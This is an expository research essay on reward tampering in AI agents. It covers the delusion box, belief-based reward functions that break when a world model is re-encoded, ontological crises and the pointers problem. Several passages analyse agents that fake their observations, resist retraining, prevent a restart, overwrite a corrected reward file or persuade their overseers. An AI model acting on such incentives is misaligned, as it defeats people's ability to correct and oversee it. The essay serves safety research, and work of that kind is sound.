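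## A reward function that reads the agent's beliefs, after the beliefs are re-encoded

The delusion box of Ring and Orseau is an extreme case of input tampering, since the agent can choose all its own observations. At each step the world produces an observation e_t, and the agent receives

o_t = d(e_t),

where d is a program that the agent writes as part of its action. At first d passes every observation through unchanged, but the agent can rewrite it to show a finished job.

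The incentive to use the delusion box can be strong. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations match its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose f fake observations are enough to match the goal, while real work takes w steps. The agent uses the box if it assigns the box's existence a probability above 2^(f − w), and may use it at lower probabilities. If three fake observations can replace ten steps of work, this threshold is 2^−7, or about 0.8%. An agent that gets utility for predicting its next observation also uses the box, because repeated observations from the box are easier to predict than observations of the world.

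Everitt and colleagues put a small delusion box on the rocks-and-diamonds board. The agent sees only four cells next to it, and its reward is the number of diamonds it sees in the goal area. Stepping on a special tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view of one of those cells, and the fake then moves with the agent. The agent earns the most reward by collecting four fakes and walking to the goal area.

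A reward function that reads the whole history of actions and observations could prevent this. It could reward the agent only for stepping up once, stepping right and then stopping, which is the best honest route on this board. But a designer who knows the route could simply program the agent to follow it.

### Hibbard's remedy

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, started from his own motives. He cares about his dogs, and though they are out of sight, he judges that they are happy because he believes they are resting in the kitchen. A film on television deceives his eyes but changes only his beliefs about make-believe worlds. He proposed that an agent should likewise infer a model of its environment and compute utility from that model instead of from its observations.

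For a history h of actions and observations, the agent picks the program q that maximises

P(h | q) · 2^(−|q|),

where |q| is the program's length. It therefore looks for a short program that makes the history likely. The program has hidden internal states, and z stands for one possible history of them. The agent's utility is the average over these possibilities:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z), summed over z.

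In Hibbard's first example, the environment has three on/off variables, which change at every step:

- s turns on if exactly one of r and v was on, and off otherwise, but with probability 0.01 it does the opposite.
- r takes the previous value of s.
- v takes the previous value of r.

The agent has two sensors, which show s and v. It can also switch on a delusion box and choose both readings itself. It scores 1 whenever it sets a separate switch, a, to the value of r, the variable that neither sensor shows.

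The agent first has to discover that r exists. During training it sees the two readings run through a cycle of seven steps, with rare interruptions. Two on/off variables have only four combinations, so they cannot represent every position in a cycle of seven. If the agent switches the box on for a few steps and then off again, the cycle usually resumes at the correct step, so something other than the readings must store the position. The shortest rules that explain these observations contain a third variable.

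After training, an agent that leaves the box off scores 1 at every step, because r now equals the value of s that it saw one step ago. If it switches the box on permanently, it can no longer see s change at random. Under the rules above, its guess about r would be right about 72% of the time after 70 steps without real readings, and about 50% of the time after 700. Fake readings add nothing to its utility, so it leaves the box off.

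The agent has a motive to keep observing because its environment is random. Hibbard points out that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model would place no extra value on further observations.

### Specifications that have to find their variable

A designer writes the utility function before the agent has learned a model, so the function cannot refer to r directly. Hibbard requires the function to begin as a set of specifications, which the agent later matches to structures in the learned model. In the example, the specification is a short phrase about the variable that neither sensor shows. For an agent in the physical world, the specifications might include a person's name, address and photographs.

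These specifications are assumptions about the environment. A specification may match nothing in the model, or several things, and then the agent fails or keeps learning to try to find a match. Hibbard accepts that his approach will not work in arbitrary environments, but expects it to work for agents that people design for the physical world. He assumes a matching algorithm exists but does not supply one.

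The specification can match exactly one variable and still reverse the goal. Suppose the agent learned a model that stores n, the opposite of r. In this model, n takes the opposite of the previous s, v takes the opposite of the previous n, and s usually turns on if n and v were equal. The model predicts every reading exactly as well as the original. The specification matches only n, so the agent would set its switch to the opposite of r. It would score 1 at every step by its own model and 0 by the designer's standard.

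Hibbard's agent avoids this model only because the extra negations make the program longer. If the negated rules were shorter in some environment, the agent's preference for shorter programs would select the wrong sign.

The designer of a toy problem can inspect the variables and notice such an error. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, warn that designers may struggle to write a good utility function by hand if they cannot interpret how the agent represents the world, for example because the agent uses a neural network.

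### Reward as a function of belief

Everitt and colleagues adapt Hibbard's idea to reinforcement learning. Their agent keeps a belief state, B_t, which summarises what it has seen and done. B_t can be a list of probabilities for the possible states of the world, or the internal state of a neural network. The reward is R(B_t; Θ), so observations affect the reward only by changing the agent's beliefs.

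A reward function that reads the agent's beliefs can work on the board with fake diamonds. The agent starts with a clear view, and if it tries to add a fifth fake, all the fakes disappear. Keeping track of where the real diamond is therefore helps a model predict later observations. The reward function can then read the real diamond's position from the belief state, provided that it decodes that state correctly.

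Everitt and colleagues give an example of how that interpretation can fail. One world model may represent 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). Suppose the diamond is in the goal area in state 1 and outside it in state 2, and the reward is the first coordinate minus the second.

| Coding | 90% sure the diamond is in | 90% sure the diamond is outside | What the agent does |
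|---|---|---|---|
| Old | (0.9, 0.1), reward +0.8 | (0.1, 0.9), reward −0.8 | pushes the diamond in |
| New | (0.1, 0.9), reward −0.8 | (0.9, 0.1), reward +0.8 | keeps the diamond out |

The agent now works against its old goal because two numbers in the encoding of its beliefs have been swapped. The board, the agent's confidence, its predictions and the reward function are all unchanged.

For planning, changing the world model has the same effect as changing the reward function, because the agent's later actions will serve a different goal. A TI-considering agent takes this into account. In its diagram, a path runs from its present action through the next world model and the next action to later beliefs, as the present model would represent them, and then to reward. Claim 8 is that such an agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its world model. If it expects retraining to swap the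 coordinates with ten steps left, each of those steps would be worth −0.8 instead of +0.8 under its present coding. It would give up as much as 16 points to prevent the retraining, even if the new model predicted the world better.

A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its current world model would guide all its later actions. According to Claim 9, such an agent has no instrumental goal to influence its world model. This claim assumes that the reward function is fixed and that the world model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

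Everitt and colleagues infer from Claim 9 that the relation between states and beliefs stays stable, since the agent does not tamper with its model. They also note that further training can change the model, and Claim 9 does not prevent this because it only removes a motive for tampering. A TI-ignoring agent does nothing to resist such training, and if the training swaps the coordinates, the agent will pursue the reversed goal from the next step on.

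### Why one world has many codes

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, define learning a world model as recovering the latent variables that generated the data. They restate a known lemma that shows why data alone cannot guarantee this. An invertible transformation can turn any set of latent variables into independent standard Gaussian variables, whose joint distribution does not change under rotation. Transforming the true latent variables, rotating the result and undoing the transformation therefore produces different latent variables that have the same distribution and fit the observations equally well.

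Further assumptions narrow the choice of representation. Zhang and colleagues treat every variable as a bit equal to +1 or −1. Their network learns many tasks at once and finds the solution of lowest total degree, a measure of complexity based on how many variables a formula multiplies together. If the tasks are a uniform sample of all possible tasks, every representation that keeps the necessary information has the same average complexity, so minimizing complexity doesn't favour the true variables. If tasks with simple formulas in the true variables are more common, the network recovers those variables, up to their order and sign, as the number of tasks grows without limit. The result can fail for network architectures that make the wrong formulas simple.

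A reward function that reads particular coordinates has to match both their order and their signs. Two variables x and y have eight possible codes that differ only in order and sign.

| Coordinates in the new code | What "first minus second" computes |
|---|---|
| (x, y) or (−y, −x) | x − y, as intended |
| (y, x) or (−x, −y) | y − x, the reverse |
| (x, −y) or (y, −x) | x + y |
| (−x, y) or (−y, x) | −x − y |

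Only two of the eight codes preserve the goal. With ten variables there are about 3.7 billion codes. The theorem allows both the swapped belief coordinates and the negated variable in Hibbard's example.

Re-encoding affects some goals less than others. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) studies models that learn by predicting their own representations of observations. Under its assumptions, which include Gaussian latent variables, any cost that is unaffected by rotations and reflections carries over from the true world to the learned code. The distance between two states is such a cost, but the first coordinate minus the second is not, because swapping the coordinates is a reflection and reverses the reward. Designers could therefore reward an agent for getting close to an example state. They would have to store the example as an observation and encode it again with each new model,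 because its old code would represent a different state.

These results show that other codes are possible, but not that a particular model will move from one to another. There is evidence that neural networks do change their codes during training. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to tell derivable problems from underivable ones. On one of the original language models it was 99% accurate, and a positive score meant "derivable". After reinforcement learning, in the ten runs from that model in which the behaviour under study collapsed, the average score was between +22 and +27 for derivable problems and between +2 and +13 for underivable ones. The probe still ranked the two groups in the right order on average, but both averages were now on the "derivable" side of its old cutoff of zero.

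Performance on the task may not reveal such a problem. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, found that two agents, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, could earn high rewards in simple control tasks even though the latent states their models predicted soon diverged from those the models later inferred from observations. In a separate test, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed the true state of a simulated cart and pole through an invertible nonlinear transformation, which preserved all the information. A linear reader then recovered the state poorly, while a nonlinear reader recovered it perfectly.

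In a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) argues that agents with bad models will have serious failures much simpler than wireheading. For example, if he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is a good reply when the model predicts badly, because the agent would also do badly at ordinary tasks. But re-encoding doesn't require a bad model. An agent with swapped coordinates could recognise the pistol, predict exactly what it would do, and use that knowledge to pursue the reverse of its goal.

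### Freezing, translating and retraining

The simplest remedy is to stop training the world model. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a bound on how much a changing code can alter a score:

change in score ≤ L × distance the code has moved,

where L measures how steeply the scoring function responds to its input. In the swap example the code moves by about 1.13 and L is about 1.41. The bound is therefore 1.6, which is exactly the change from +0.8 to −0.8. If the model is frozen, the distance is zero and so is the change.

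If the world model is frozen, the agent stops learning about the world, but Hibbard expects that agents in many real settings should continue to learn after training. Designers could keep a frozen copy for scoring and use a newer model for predictions. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses a similar arrangement to train a program that writes practice problems. A probe reads the reward from a frozen model, so the program being trained cannot raise its reward by shifting its own internal activity. A planning agent could use this arrangement only if its newer model predicted observations that the frozen copy could take as input. The Dreamer agents' models can reconstruct observations, but MuZero's training does not require its model to do so.

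A frozen scorer also keeps its mistakes, and an agent can learn to exploit them. In one experiment in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), language models were trained against a frozen scorer that penalised harmful answers. The internal activity of one model, Llama, stayed close to that of the original. With extended training, however, the answers became long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the scorer rated as harmless.

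Designers can instead translate the reward function whenever the model changes. If T is the transformation from old beliefs to new ones, the new reward function is

R_new(b) = R_old(T⁻¹(b)).

For the swap, this gives "second minus first". Designers could estimate T by running both models on the same recorded observations and comparing their belief states. If they know the order was either kept or reversed, one record is enough, unless the agent is exactly 50% confident. For a large neural network, T could be a complicated function, and the estimate would be reliable only for situations like the recorded ones. The records may not include tampered states, and an error in the estimate for those states could give the agent a reason to tamper.

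Translation also changes the TI-considering agent's incentives. Everitt and colleagues note that this agent can preserve its objective by making sure that any update to the world model comes with a matching update to the reward function. It would then have less reason to resist learning, but it would have a reason to influence its own reward function.

Training the reward function and the world model together does not solve the problem either. The agent in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) learns its reward from demonstrations. When the researchers let errors in predicted reward and value shape the agent's representation too, the representation collapsed in four of five runs. While the representation was collapsed, the reward could not distinguish the demonstrations from the robot's own behaviour, and the number of successes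 fell by more than half.

Designers can retrain the reward function on old labels without knowing T. They keep the original observations and their labels, pass the observations through the new model, and fit the reward function again. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) does this with probes that guide the training of language models, refitting them on the same labelled examples as training changes the model. The paper warns that a frozen probe's score can fall while the undesired behaviour continues.

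Refitting may recover only part of what a probe loses. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 as a language model learned from rewards for coding. A probe refitted at each stage fell to 0.792, so refitting avoided about half of the loss. Old labels also provide no direct evidence about situations that nobody had labelled. Refitting to them doesn't answer Demski's objection to learned classifiers either, because "whatever people labelled positive" fits the labels after every refit.

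Everitt and Hutter propose a check that does not require designers to find the tampered sensor in the agent's representation. For each state an action might lead to, the agent predicts the reward signal it will receive and, from its current beliefs about the true utility function, the reward that function would give. It considers only actions for which the two predictions agree. If an action would fix the sensor at 1, the agent is certain that it will receive a 1 but much less certain that the true utility function would give a 1, so it rules the action out.

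In a toy problem with 20 states, a standard agent always chose a state where a delusion made the reward appear to be 3, the maximum. Under most settings, the agent with the check considered only states without delusions. It needed two well-chosen states that the researchers knew were free of delusion in order to infer its beliefs about the utility function. The proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward.

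The utility functions in this scheme still take states as their input, so a new encoding can make them wrong too, but the check might expose the error. Suppose retraining swapped the coordinates but left the utility functions unchanged. The world model would correctly predict a high reward signal for pushing the diamond in, while the outdated utility functions would predict a low one. The agent would rule out this legitimate plan, and if the predictions also disagreed for every other plan, it would have no permitted action left. Designers would notice an agent that had stopped working sooner than one that was keeping diamonds out of the goal area.

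## A world model replaced by a new one: ontological crises

When training swaps two coordinates of a belief state, the variables behind the code stay the same, so designers can undo the swap. But if an agent replaces its world model with one that has different variables, there may be no transformation to invert. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model of its environment, including its states and objects. If the designers stated the goal in terms of the old ontology, the agent can't score a state of the new one until the goal is translated.

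De Blanc's example is an agent taught classical physics, whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, but a quantum model may contain no reference to atoms.

An agent with a fixed ontology never faces this crisis, though de Blanc thinks it would not be very powerful. An agent whose utility depends only on what it perceives also avoids the crisis, because a new model doesn't change the set of possible perceptions. De Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory because the agent may manipulate its reward signal. But a current-reward-function agent that scores the states of a learned model is exposed to the crisis.

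### Mapping the new states onto the old ones

De Blanc works with finite-state models, in which the world is in one of n hidden states. When the agent takes action x, an n × n matrix T^x gives the probability of each next state. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old model O_0 and the new model O_1 may have different numbers of states, but they must share the same actions and readings.

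The method looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The agent values a new state at the average utility of the old states, weighted by those probabilities.

De Blanc wants φ to depend on the structure of the models and not on the names of their states. If the two models are nearly the same, φ should nearly match their states one to one. He therefore also looks for a map back, φ⁻¹, which need not be a true inverse, and asks that each model be able to simulate the other:

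- φ⁻¹ T_0^x φ should be close to T_1^x, and φ T_1^x φ⁻¹ close to T_0^x, for every action x.
- A_0 φ should be close to A_1, and A_1 φ⁻¹ close to A_0.

The first product translates a state of the new model into states of the old one, applies the old model's transition and translates the result back. De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect approximation and infinite for one that gives zero probability to something that can happen. A program searches for the two maps with the smallest total divergence.

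### A corridor that turns out to be longer

In de Blanc's worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it sees whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

The program started from random maps, improved them in small steps and found several local optima. This table gives the best φ from ten runs. The third column is for De Blanc's goal. The fourth is for a different goal, included for comparison, which is to stand in the third of the old cells.

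| New cell | Old cells that φ assigns | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is the old third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still goes to the right end, as de Blanc thinks it should. He allows that, "stretching plausibility a bit", it might instead stop one cell short because the corridor is longer than the agent expected.

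The map reproduces the ends of the corridor much better than the middle. A step right from the new middle cell always leads to cell 4, but the simulation through the old model gives cell 4 a probability of only 0.36 and the right end 0.50. Translating the middle cell into the old model and back returns it with a probability of just 0.28, although De Blanc describes the combined maps as close to the identity. The goal still transfers because it concerns a cell that the sensors identify.

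De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it can't be computed for large ontologies. The method also doesn't cover new sensors, time steps of a different size or continuous models. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a stricter kind of translation, a linear map that recovers one ontology's features exactly from another's.

### When "my reward function" becomes three things

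De Blanc translates a goal about the world, but a current-reward-function agent also has to translate the variable that stands for its reward function. Suppose its old model of the rocks-and-diamonds board had a single variable, Θ, for the reward function. The new model has a file on disk, a copy of the file in memory, and a procedure people use to decide what to write in the file. The reward program reads the copy in memory, and the computer refreshes that copy from the file whenever it restarts. As long as all three agree, Θ could correspond to any of them.

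Now suppose memory holds the wrong setting, (−1, 1), which rewards rocks. People have just corrected the file to (1, −1), but the computer has not restarted. If the agent leaves people alone, they will keep (1, −1). If it spends some time persuading them that rocks are valuable too, they will choose (1, 1).

The agent has three plans. It can keep one diamond in the goal area for eight steps, keep one rock there for eight steps, or persuade the people first and then keep a diamond and a rock there for six steps.

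| What the agent takes as its reward function | Diamond | Rock | Persuade, then both | What a TI-considering agent protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The values in memory | −8 | 8 | 0 | the values in memory, against the restart |
| The file | 8 | −8 | 0 | the file, against later edits |
| An even mixture of memory and file | 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| What people will decide under each plan | 8 | −8 | 12 | the procedure, but not people's opinions |
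| What people would decide without the agent's influence | 8 | −8 | 0 | the procedure and its independence |

If Θ becomes the values in memory, the agent gathers rocks. A TI-considering agent predicts that it will gather diamonds after the restart, so it has a reason to prevent the restart or overwrite the corrected file. A TI-ignoring agent gathers rocks too, but only until the restart.

If Θ becomes the file, the agent switches to diamonds at once and ignores the values in memory, even though they still determine its reward signal. People get the behaviour they want this time, but a TI-considering agent will have a reason to stop them from editing the file again.

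The mixture resembles the map de Blanc's program found for the middle cell. Here the mixture averages two opposite settings, so every plan scores 0 and the agent has no reason to do anything.

Treating people's decision as the reward function looks more promising. Everitt and colleagues suggest that an agent whose reward function comes from a learning process should maximise the output it predicts from its current process. This removes the motive to replace the process but not the motive to persuade people, because persuasion changes the process's output without changing the process. By persuading them, the agent gets 12 points instead of 8. TI-ignoring agents also have this motive.

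To remove it, designers can make the process uninfluenceable, so that its expected output is the same whatever the agent does. One design uses the reward function that people would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there. This design requires the agent to learn how people make decisions, and the agent may ignore a real update that people would not have made under the safe policy. Everitt and colleagues therefore propose making the agent TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process itself. If the process causes trouble, people can replace it with one that always returns the current reward function.

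De Blanc's criterion would favour memory over the other two. Suppose a rock is in the goal area, so that the reward signal, one of the agent's sensor readings, reveals the value in memory, and the agent receives +1. A map that took Θ from the file alone would have predicted −1 with certainty, so its divergence would be infinite. The map must therefore give the value in memory some weight. The criterion preserves Θ's role in predicting what the agent senses, but designers may have wanted to preserve its role as a record of their wishes.

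### When the function survives but the diamonds do not

An agent can also know exactly which function is its reward function but find that its new world model doesn't contain the things that function counts. The article *ontology identification* describes hypothetical programmers who know atomic physics but not nuclear physics, and who want an agent to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The agent's world model represents a carbon atom as an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it, and its utility function counts type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others.

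Then the agent learns nuclear physics. If its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no objects of type 6, the function still runs but returns 0 for every future. Planning with the current reward function doesn't help. The agent has query access and holds the right function fixed, but it still can't tell a universe full of diamond from an empty one. A TI-considering agent that foresaw this would have a reason to avoid learning nuclear physics, since its later self would stop making diamonds.

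People would expect the agent to redefine carbon as a nucleus with six protons and carry on. The article calls this utility rebinding and reports no known candidate formula for it. Rebinding can also require a value judgment. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, and the old function doesn't determine whether a diamond made of it counts. The article compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone who has only valued whole human minds has to decide how to value a mind with some of the same parts.

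The agent could ask its programmers, but it would have to find them in the new model. If the old model defined programmers as things made of carbon atoms, the agent can't find them in the new one, just as it can't find diamonds. An agent that takes people's decisions as its reward function has the same difficulty.

The article expects an agent to find a more efficient way of representing diamonds long before it discovers new physical laws, and the new representation could break the function just as well. One suggestion is to write a program that recognises diamond by its structure, as things bonded to four similar things, and to run it again after every change of model. For this to work, designers would need to constrain the agent's models to a language they understand well enough to search.

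### Keeping one ontology forever

One reply to de Blanc is that the crisis never happens if the designers write the agent's utility function and its prior (the probabilities it starts with) in the same ontology. Every hypothesis the agent considers then uses that ontology, so the utility function still applies when learning moves probability from one hypothesis to another. The agent never makes the switch between ontologies that causes trouble for de Blanc's agent.

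If an agent's ontology doesn't fit the world and is too poor to express a good explanation, the agent predicts worse and worse. If the ontology is rich enough, the agent builds an explanation from the parts it already has. The diamond article describes an agent of this second kind, AIXI-atomic. It is a variant of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable explanation of its inputs. AIXI-atomic considers only universes made of classical atoms. The simplest such universe that explains quantum experiments contains an enormous computer, also made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's camera shows.

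AIXI-atomic then tries to maximise diamond in the universe outside the computer. According to the article, it is unclear what the agent would do, but it would have no reason to make diamonds in the world people live in. Even a small probability of a classical universe is enough to produce this behaviour. Suppose an agent could consider other kinds of universe, gave classical ones a probability of one in a million, and had a utility function that returned the same constant for all the others. It would rank its plans entirely by what they would achieve if the universe were classical. An agent may therefore keep acting, for strange reasons, when its utility function no longer applies to most of its hypotheses.

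The same reply would keep Θ as a single variable. An agent that could not represent files and memory separately would notice that Θ sometimes changed after a restart, and it might learn a rule such as "Θ reverts when the screen goes dark". With that rule, the agent could predict every reward correctly and still mistake the people's correction for a fact of nature. The reply therefore keeps the goal defined without ensuring that it still matches what the designers meant.

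### Rewards defined by experiments

Vanessa Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019) defines reward functions that apply automatically in every ontology, so they don't need to be translated from one ontology to another. The agent does not perceive these rewards directly. For example, someone in Dominica who donates to save a life in Africa usually never sees the result, but could in principle find out.

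Kosoy shows that the obvious approach, letting reward depend on the hidden state of a model, may produce a goal that is impossible to learn. In one example, a world has a starting state worth ½, a good state worth 1 and a bad state worth 0. One of two actions always leads to the good state and the other to the bad state. The agent doesn't know which is which, and can't find out because it receives the same observation whatever happens. If it considers both possibilities equally likely, it expects ½ per step forever, which totals 5 with a discount factor of 0.9. An agent that knew the answer would get 9.5.

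The problem is that the good and bad states have different rewards, but the agent cannot observe any difference between them. Kosoy therefore assigns rewards to instrumental states. An instrumental state specifies the probability of everything the agent could observe under every possible course of action. Two states that give the same probabilities for every course of action count as one.

An instrumental reward function is a continuous, affine function R of these states. Affine means that for any two instrumental states μ and ν and any probability p,

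R(pμ + (1 − p)ν) = p R(μ) + (1 − p) R(ν).

Kosoy requires this because no experiment can distinguish a mixture of two states from a lottery between them. Continuity implies that two states have almost the same reward if their differences would show up only in the very distant future.

A second definition starts from an experiment. The agent follows a policy that is certain to stop eventually in any environment, and a bounded function r scores the resulting history h of actions and observations. The reward of the state in which the experiment began is the average score,

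R(μ) = E[r(h)].

Kosoy proves that the two definitions are equivalent. Every instrumental reward function therefore has an experiment that estimates it without bias.

The experiment can damage what the agent is trying to make. Kosoy imagines a paperclip maximiser that can shape scrap metal inside a closed box by pulling levers on the outside. Opening a shutter lets the agent see the metal but also makes the machinery ruin its shape. To keep paperclips in the box, the agent has to leave the shutter closed most of the time and rely on what it learned from occasional looks.

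Kosoy's performance guarantee covers a simpler case, in which the agent sees the whole state but doesn't know what it implies for reward. A robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight can see which ball is which, yet it must weigh some to learn which metal is heavier. The guarantee limits the agent's regret, the reward it expects to lose compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the regret, averaged over time, is at most a constant times

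∛[(τ + t)(D + 1)(D′ + 1)(1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ))].

Here t is the longest expected duration of the experiment from any state, and τ measures how much reward the agent can lose by starting in a bad state, in steps of full reward. D and D′ measure the complexity of the set of possible reward functions. If the agent's horizon, 1/(1 − γ), grows from a thousand steps to a million, this expression shrinks by a factor of about eight.

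The bound is informative only if all four quantities are finite. A finite τ rules out traps, which are mistakes the agent can never recover from.

### Holding such a reward function fixed

Designers could store the experiment and its scoring rule outside the world model, defined only in terms of actions and observations. Whenever the agent adopted a new model, it would use that model to predict the result of the experiment from each state. The reward function would stay the same, though the values of particular states might change. Everitt and colleagues found that a TI-considering agent with belief-based rewards may want to preserve its old world model. This design would largely remove that motive, because a later self with a more accurate model would pursue the same goal more effectively.

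In de Blanc's corridor, for example, the experiment for the goal of standing at the right end could be to step left, then right, and score 1 if the sensor then shows the right end. Only the last cell scores 1, whether the model has four cells or five, so the agent needs no map between the models.

The old third cell is harder to match because it was both third from the left and second from the right, and a designer could have written an experiment for either description. Both experiments pick out the same cell in the four-cell corridor, but in the five-cell corridor the first picks out cell 3 and the second picks out cell 4. De Blanc's map matches the old cell to cell 4, with about half credit for cell 3, while Kosoy's approach requires the designer to choose in advance. Kosoy considers extending a reward function automatically from one ontology to the rest, for instance by taking the extension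 with the shortest description, but leaves this for future work. Kosoy also sees no reason why de Blanc's maps should produce an instrumental reward function.

The agent could likewise test the file by reading it, the memory by observing the reward for a rock, and the people by asking them. Any of these experiments gives the agent a goal that still applies when its model changes, but someone has to choose which one to use. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel later developed a theory in which each hypothesis may have its own ontology of physical states. Roughly speaking, the theory determines which computations the universe runs. A reward function is a computation, so such a theory might help an agent locate it in a new model of physics. But the theory would not determine whether the file or the memory held the right settings for that computation.

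Any such experiment can protect against tampering only if some later action would expose it. If the agent with a sheet of paper in front of its camera can remove the paper, the experiment can begin by removing it, and covering the camera earns no extra reward. But if the agent could create a false picture that no later action would ever expose, the predicted observations would be the same in the deluded state as in a truly good state, under every course of action. By Kosoy's definition, the two would be the same instrumental state and would have to receive the same reward.

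A reward function that also depends on the agent's history, like the one for the board with fake diamonds, could tell them apart. Kosoy allows such functions and calls them semi-instrumental. The agent has to remember its whole history to estimate them, and for any behaviour, some such function makes it optimal.

The regret bound gives no protection in this situation either, because it assumes that the agent can recover from every mistake. A permanent delusion is irreversible, and so is a lock that keeps people away from the file for good. Kosoy suggests letting the agent consult an advisor who knows where the traps are, and thinks a similar guarantee is plausible for that design, but has not proved one.

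## A goal stated in one model's variables and pursued in another's: the pointers problem

In an ontological crisis, an agent has to carry its goal from an old world model to a new one. A similar difficulty arises when people state a goal in terms of the things in their own world model and an AI pursues it using a different model. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) introduces this difficulty with an AI that tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures from several possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds.

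In one of these worlds, an atrocity is taking place in an obscure country. The person ranks that world low if a few of the pictures show the atrocity, perhaps in a news broadcast. If none of them show it, the person ranks the world about as high as a similar one without the atrocity. From such rankings the AI may learn that people object only to atrocities that reach the news, and it would then favour worlds where atrocities stay hidden.

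Having the AI optimise the real state of the world, instead of the person's estimate of it, assumes that the thing being estimated exists. Suppose someone wants ghosts to be happy and would not be satisfied with merely believing that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what the AI should do.

### Values as functions of latent variables

Wentworth treats a person as an agent that maximises expected utility in a causal model of the world. Most variables in such a model are latent. People infer trees, cars and other people's moods from light and sound, and they care about them more than about the light and sound. An AI built to help someone must therefore optimise a function whose inputs are variables in that person's model, and this can go wrong in several ways.

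- The variable may match nothing in the AI's model or in the world, as with ghosts or perpetual motion machines.
- The person may never compute the variable. If utility is a sum f(X_1) + f(X_2) + … and a decision affects only X_3, the person only has to compare values of f(X_3). Someone can value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever estimating it.
- The data may not settle the variable's value. Wentworth later gave the example of paying to have your name etched on a plaque and sent out of the solar system. If someone left the name off at the last minute, you might never find out.

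The AI also cannot infer the goal from people's choices alone. People choose based on their estimates, so their choices carry no information about errors in those estimates. Choices also provide little information about how much people value things they cannot affect. More generally, Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* that the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a model with a goal.

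A better world model does not remove the problem. If the AI plans with the person's model, it inherits that model's mistakes, but if it plans with its own, the inputs to the person's goal may not be defined in that model.

Wentworth also considers a remedy that resembles current-reward-function planning, with a person in the role of the reward function. The AI describes the actions it could take, and the person ranks the actions instead of pictures of their results. This would work for an ideal reasoner with an accurate model and unlimited computing power. Real people can't predict everything an action will lead to, and their models may be unable to represent some actions. For example, a premodern thinker could not have ranked a plan that involved genetic engineering.

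### What "the robot's reward function" refers to

The problem also affects goals that people write themselves. In the comments on the essay, a reader questioned whether "human values" refers to anything unique, since a human body can be described at many levels and one can ascribe different wants to it at each. Wentworth answered with the example of a robot whose designer has hard-coded a utility function and a world model. Describing the robot as an electronic circuit may suggest different goals from describing it as assembly code, but the designer still knows what "the utility function I hard-coded into the robot" means. The phrase names a concept in the designer's own model, which determines the level of description. Wentworth thought it fairly clear that the phrase corresponds to something unambiguous in the real world, but added that specifying exactly what it corresponds to is an instance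 of the pointers problem.

A current-reward-function agent faces this instance directly. It is supposed to hold "my reward function" fixed, and that phrase comes from the designer's model.

In an invented example, the designer of a warehouse robot writes a source file with instructions to count the diamonds in the goal area and subtract the number of rocks. When the robot's computer starts, it translates the file into a program and runs it. The running process reads the camera and produces the reward signal. The designer might use "reward function" to mean the file, the process, or the mathematical function that the file specifies and the process computes, which assigns a number to each combination of diamonds and rocks.

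The reward function written in the file and the one the process computes can differ even if nobody tampers with either. Suppose the process stores its result as a signed eight-bit integer. The largest value it can store is 127, so the 128th diamond makes the result jump to −128. For 200 diamonds, the function in the file gives 200, but the process gives −56. An agent that maximizes the process's result would therefore stop at 127 diamonds. "The function both compute" is undefined for 200 diamonds, because the two values differ there.

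The choice also changes which acts count as tampering. In each row of this table, the robot acts without permission.

| Act | If the reward function is the file | If it is the process | If it is the function both compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the file without restarting the computer | tampering | no tampering until a restart | tampering, since the file stops computing it |
| Patches the running process | no tampering | tampering | tampering, since the process stops computing it |
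| Replaces the process with a faster program that gives the same outputs | no tampering | tampering | no tampering |
| Repairs the eight-bit limit | no tampering | tampering | no tampering up to 127, undefined above |

A designer who wanted to penalise tampering would have to define it as either a change to the file or a change to the process. The first definition would miss the patch, which designers worry about most. The second would catch the patch but also punish a harmless speed-up.

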